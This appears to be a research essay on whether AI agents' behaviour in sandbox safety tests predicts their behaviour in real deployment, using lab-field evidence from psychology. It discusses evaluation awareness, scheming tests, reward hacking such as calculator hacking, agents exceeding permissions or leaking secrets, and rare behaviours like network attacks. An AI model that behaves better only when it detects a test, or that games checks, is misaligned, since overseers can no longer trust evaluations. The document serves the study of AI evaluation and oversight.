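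Sandbox tests could be biased in either direction. A model that recognizes a safety test might behave better than usual, so the test would understate the risk in open use. But a model might attack a network more freely if it treats the network as fictional and the attack as harmless, and the test would then overstate the risk.

### Sorting the cases

| Comparison | Held constant | Changed | Verdict |
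|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forecasts for chat | Model, grading, kind of conversation | Particular conversations, software environment | Mostly the same direction and similar size, with some reversals |
| OpenAI's reconstruction of coding tasks | Model, tasks, grading | Responses from tools | Similar size |
| METR's automated tests and maintainers | Model, tasks, code | Standard of judgement | Same direction, different size |
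| Simulated and real shops | General task | Customers, length, set-up | Undecidable |
| AISI's live and simulated internet | One of the models, general kind of task | Scenario, instructions, outcome counted | Undecidable |
| Anthropic's "real" and "test" runs | Model | What the model said about the scenario | Undecidable |

Two results from the chat forecasts are exceptions to the main verdict in their row of the table. The clearest reversal is calculator hacking, which the simulation predicted would fall by more than four-fifths but which more than tripled. The forecast for sexual content in GPT-5.2 was also in the wrong direction. METR's comparison is an incomplete test of transfer because nobody used the code.

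None of the reversals between simulation and real use involves an agent acting on the outside world. This offers little reassurance, because agents dealt with people outside a simulation only in the real shops and the live-internet runs, and neither has a sandbox counterpart close enough to reveal a reversal.

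## Which agent behaviours are likely to transfer

In studies of people, laboratory and field results agreed best when the effect was large, when both settings used similar tasks and outcomes, and when the behaviour depended little on who was watching or present. Hardly any studies compare the same agent behaviour in a sandbox and in open deployment, so these three features are a reasonable starting point for predicting which behaviours will transfer. The predictions below are all inferences from the human evidence, and nobody has tested them as a set.

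### Three features and what they predict

In studies of people, effect size is the best-supported predictor of whether a laboratory result holds in the field. In *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, the lab-field correlation was .47 for small laboratory effects, .56 for medium ones and .83 for large ones, and small effects reversed most often. Much of this is because a small change can reverse an effect that is close to zero, which is also true for agents. A warning that cuts an agent's rule-breaking from 40% to 5% of sandbox runs should also help in real use, but a cut from 6% to 5% could easily vanish or reverse.

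OpenAI's chat forecasts offer a partial check on whether larger predicted changes are more reliable. The forecasts were best at predicting direction where the actual rate changed most, but a developer doesn't know the actual change before release. They can instead be sorted by predicted change, as Mitchell sorted his pairs by laboratory effect. Williams and colleagues got the direction right in 10 of the 12 cases where they predicted a change of at least a factor of 1.5, and in 10 of the other 15 (recalculated from their published rates). Larger predicted changes look more reliable, but with 27 cases the difference could be due to chance.

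Some experimental evidence, mainly from Wang and Navarro-Martinez's increasingly realistic dictator games, suggests that behaviour transfers better when the task and outcome in the lab closely match those in the field. *Field experiments a bridge between lab and naturally occurring data* argues that for many laboratory games a representative environment matters more than a representative sample of people. If the same holds for agents, testers should prioritise realistic tools and files over testing more models.

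The agent evidence mostly fits. Misbehaviour rates were similar when OpenAI reconstructed its employees' coding tasks, and METR found a large gap when only the standard of judgement changed. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compared changes in coding agents' benchmark scores with changes in real users' ratings, across several kinds of task. The changes correlated at .66 between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, but at −.11 between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. The analysis was exploratory, and users may rate an agent on much besides whether its code passes a test.

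Independence from other people has the weakest support. That support comes from a few reviews, such as those on flattery and leadership, and from an interpretation made only after the results were known.

| Feature | Evidence in people | Prediction for agents (inferred) | Evidence from agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large effect | Strong, but partly arithmetic | Large differences between models or instructions keep their direction | Weak support from chat forecasts |
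| Same task and outcome | Moderate, with a few experiments | Rates carry over if tools, instructions and judging match | Some support from coding tasks |
| Little dependence on others | Weak | Solitary work carries over better than negotiation or work under observation | No matched test |

### A coding task and a negotiation

Suppose an agent has to fix a fault in one function of a program, using the code and a set of tests. In the sandbox, a new model fixes 80% of such faults and an older model fixes 50%. The task involves nobody else, the gap is large, and if the company that uses the agent runs the same tests, success is measured the same way in both settings. All three features favour transfer, so the new model should stay ahead in real use.

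The 80% is less certain than the lead, partly because it depends on the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and controls what it sees. On *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of 94 tasks based on companies' real requirements, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 with one scaffold and 53.45 with another. If a change of scaffold lowered the new model's score by 11 points and didn't affect the older model's, a 30-point lead would shrink to 19 points, but a 5-point lead would reverse. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) describes a scaffold that affected models this unequally, raising one to the maximum score on one measure and leaving another unchanged.

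*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives another reason to trust one agent's lead over another more than either agent's score. Across eight benchmarks, the ranking of agents held up better than their absolute scores when evaluators ran only a selection of the tasks. This support is indirect because the comparison includes no results from outside the benchmarks.

Suppose an agent must agree a price with a supplier by Friday, and its instructions forbid it to reveal the most its company would pay. The supplier's sales manager threatens to walk away unless the agent tells her that figure. In the sandbox, a second model plays the sales manager. Whether the agent keeps the secret may depend on how hard the manager pushes, and a simulated manager may give up sooner than a real one. An agent that keeps the secret in the sandbox may therefore reveal it in a real negotiation.

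A comparison of two models could reverse when the mix of situations changes, even if each model behaves the same way in any given situation. In an invented example, model A reveals the figure in 1% of polite negotiations and 12% of insistent ones, while model B reveals it in 4% of both, so which model reveals it more often overall depends on the share of negotiations that are insistent.

| Setting | Share of insistent negotiations | Model A reveals the figure | Model B reveals the figure |
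|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | 10% | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| Open deployment | 50% | 6.5% | 4.0% |

A company that chose model A because of the sandbox result would have picked the worse model for the real job. A company can reasonably expect the ban to help, because a clear ban will seldom make an agent reveal more, but the sandbox is a poor guide to how often the ban will fail or which model will follow it better.

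There is too little evidence on agents' restraint to test this. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked in opposite orders in OpenAI's and AISI's simulations, but both simulations were sandboxes rather than field settings. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) measures 37 behaviours of models under pressure, but leaves comparing its scores with incident reports and user complaints to future work.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

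Psychologists can rarely put the same person through a laboratory study and a field study without the first affecting the second. AI researchers can run the same version of a model on identical inputs in both settings, as often as they like, and no run affects the next unless the set-up stores memory between runs. Matched designs are therefore easy to run wherever the real system is safe to use. But 300 runs of one model are more like one person tested 300 times than like 300 people, so the result may not apply to a different model.

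By the time researchers have compared an agent's sandbox and field results, people might no longer be using that agent, or might be using it with different tools. The next model usually arrives soon; OpenAI's forecasts covered four released between August 2025 and March 2026. Behaviour also changes while a single model is in use. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found more variation between weeks of one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although the largest changes came between models. Changes to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, may explain some of the weekly variation.

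Agents also differ from people in how consistently they recognize a test. People in a laboratory nearly always know they are in a study, so the published lab-field correlations already include the effect of that knowledge. An agent may recognize one sandbox as a test and miss another, and its successor may recognize both.

Models do seem to register the difference internally. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models, and for every model the classifier could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. (AUROC is the chance that the classifier rates a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 would be guessing.)

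It is less clear how often models act on the difference. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between the two contexts. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes tests for scheming in which explicit reasoning about being tested could reduce a model's covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them. Because researchers intervened on the reasoning, this is better evidence of cause than sorting runs by what the model said.

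A more realistic environment would only partly solve the problem. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses records of AISI staff working with a coding agent to distinguish between two sources of a model's awareness that it is being tested, the task and the environment. Awareness from the task may be unavoidable, because many of the risks arise only in high-stakes jobs that people probably don't give to models yet, so a model that knew how it is normally used could reasonably suspect a test. This should matter little when an agent is asked to fix a bug, but a great deal when it is suddenly put in charge of, for example, a power station.

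Developers can at least compare how often a model mentions being tested in safety evaluations and in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) did this for a model called Beam and found similar rates, except in a test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). This is only mildly reassuring, because a model can often recognise a test without saying so.

### Behaviours too rare for a sandbox to show

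The behaviours that matter most, such as an attack on a real network, may be too rare to appear in a sandbox at all. If an agent does something in a share p of independent runs, the chance of seeing no case in 300 runs is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If a behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, there is about a 5% chance that 300 runs will include no cases of it. So after 300 runs with no cases, the true rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 10,000 cases in a million real sessions. Lowering this upper limit to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs with no cases, and a million sessions could still contain ten.

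The comparisons in psychology can't be used to predict rare behaviours, because they concern averages of fairly common behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method for language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A prompt that produces no harmful answer the first time may still produce one if it is repeated a thousand times, so they estimate the probability of a harmful answer, p, for every prompt in a small test set. They then take the ten highest values and extend the trend to larger numbers of prompts. They found that log(1/p) for the riskiest prompt tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

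In the invented example below, testers have measured the first two rows and the factor is 1.5.

| Number of prompts | log(1/p) for the riskiest prompt | Chance that it produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | 13% |

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin, but it is much better than assuming there is no risk because testing found no cases. The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same population as the real ones, so it can help forecast rare behaviour but doesn't account for a change of setting. It would not have helped with the negotiation if real sales managers pushed harder than simulated ones.

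### The case that the human record is no guide

A sceptic could argue that the human evidence has no bearing on agents. On this view, laboratory and field results agree in people because the same habits, fears and loyalties operate in both places. Nobody knows whether a language model has anything equally stable, and a word like "restraint" may group together behaviours that have different causes within the model. *Xeno-Interpretability* suggests that evaluation awareness, similarly, may be a collection of partly related phenomena instead of a single property. The sceptic could add that the correlation of about .7 between laboratory and field results reflects the topics psychologists chose to study, so there is no reason to expect the same number for agents.

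Nobody should quote the .7 correlation from human studies as the likely agreement between sandbox and deployment. But many of the lessons from those studies concern measurement more than people, so they should also apply to AI agents. Small differences reverse easily, a change in the mix of situations can flip an average, and leaving out pairs with disappointing results inflates a correlation.

The objection is stronger against predictions that assume agents share a human motive, such as those based on Levitt and List's concern that people are more generous when watched. A model that recognizes a test may behave better or worse because of it, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) also notes. The human results on being watched are therefore a reason to check whether awareness of a test changes an agent's behaviour, but they do not predict the direction of the change.

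### A design for a proper comparison

A proper comparison would start with effects instead of levels, such as the change in how often an agent exceeds its permissions when its instructions mention a deadline. The researchers would list all the effects before collecting data, ideally by drawing them at random from a longer list, so that they could not favour behaviours that already looked stable. They would also decide in advance what a positive sign means, for example always more of the unwanted behaviour, because the choice of signs alone moved the 1999 correlation from .72 to .48.

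Companies already collect some of the field results. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that teams in 75% of its case studies evaluated their agents without a benchmark set, relying on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. This helps explain why matched pairs of laboratory and field results are scarce. But an A/B test, which randomly gives each user one of two versions, is a field experiment, so a company could complete the pair by running the same two versions in a sandbox.

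The researchers would change one feature at a time between the sandbox and the real system, perhaps replacing simulated tools with real ones and then simulated users with real people. Coppock and Green illustrate the benefit with 16 hypothetical experiments. Together, the 16 results show that moving to the field raises the effect by 1 unit on average and that changing the type of people shifts it by 2, which no single pair of experiments could show. If a change makes no difference, later sandboxes can ignore that feature. The researchers should also work backwards from the real system, since real people might matter only once the tools are real.

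They would then report every pair. Registering the predictions in advance would make omissions visible and help expose mistakes. For example, Williams and colleagues had registered one of the previous model's rates as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7. The error favoured their simulation, and they corrected it and published the results from before and after the correction.

The design also needs a baseline for how well two sandboxes agree. Two teams could each build a sandbox from the same written description of a job, without sharing code. Suppose both sandboxes correlated at .70 with real use. If they correlated at .75 with each other, moving to real use would have reduced agreement very little, but if they correlated at .95, the loss would be serious. Two separate deployments would provide a similar baseline for the field, where agreement may also be modest, since Mitchell's three types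 of field study correlated with one another at only .43 to .63.

Coppock and Green had no such baseline and estimated the effect of random error instead. According to *Errata on Coppock and Green (2015)*, they squared the reliabilities by mistake, and the correct values are .88 and .90 instead of .78 and .82. With a small correction to the raw correlation as well, the adjusted figure becomes

0.65 / √(0.88 × 0.90) = 0.73

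This replaces their original .80, so random error was hiding less agreement than they had thought.

The number of pairs matters as much as the design. The table gives the approximate 95% confidence interval for an observed correlation of .70, assuming the pairs are independent.

| Pairs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 12 | .21 to .91 |
| 50 | .52 to .82 |
| 100 | .58 to .79 |
| 200 | .62 to .76 |

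A correlation of .70 across 12 pairs of sandbox and field results could come from a sandbox that predicts field behaviour very poorly or very well. Researchers would need about 107 pairs per correlation to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true sandbox-to-field correlation of .70 from a baseline of .85, or somewhat fewer if both correlations used the same behaviours. Testing ten behaviours on ten similar models would not produce 100 independent pairs.

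Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% with the same 80% chance also takes about 2,300 sessions in each condition. A study of 100 such effects, with two conditions in each of two settings, would need about 920,000 sessions. That is feasible for a large developer, but probably not for an outside research group.

Even then, the study could include only behaviours mild enough to allow in real use, such as editing a file unnecessarily or slightly exceeding a budget. No company should let an agent attack a real network to complete a lab-field pair, just as psychologists cannot provoke real assaults to complete one. Evidence about the most dangerous behaviours would have to come from sandboxes, accidents, and inference from milder behaviours.
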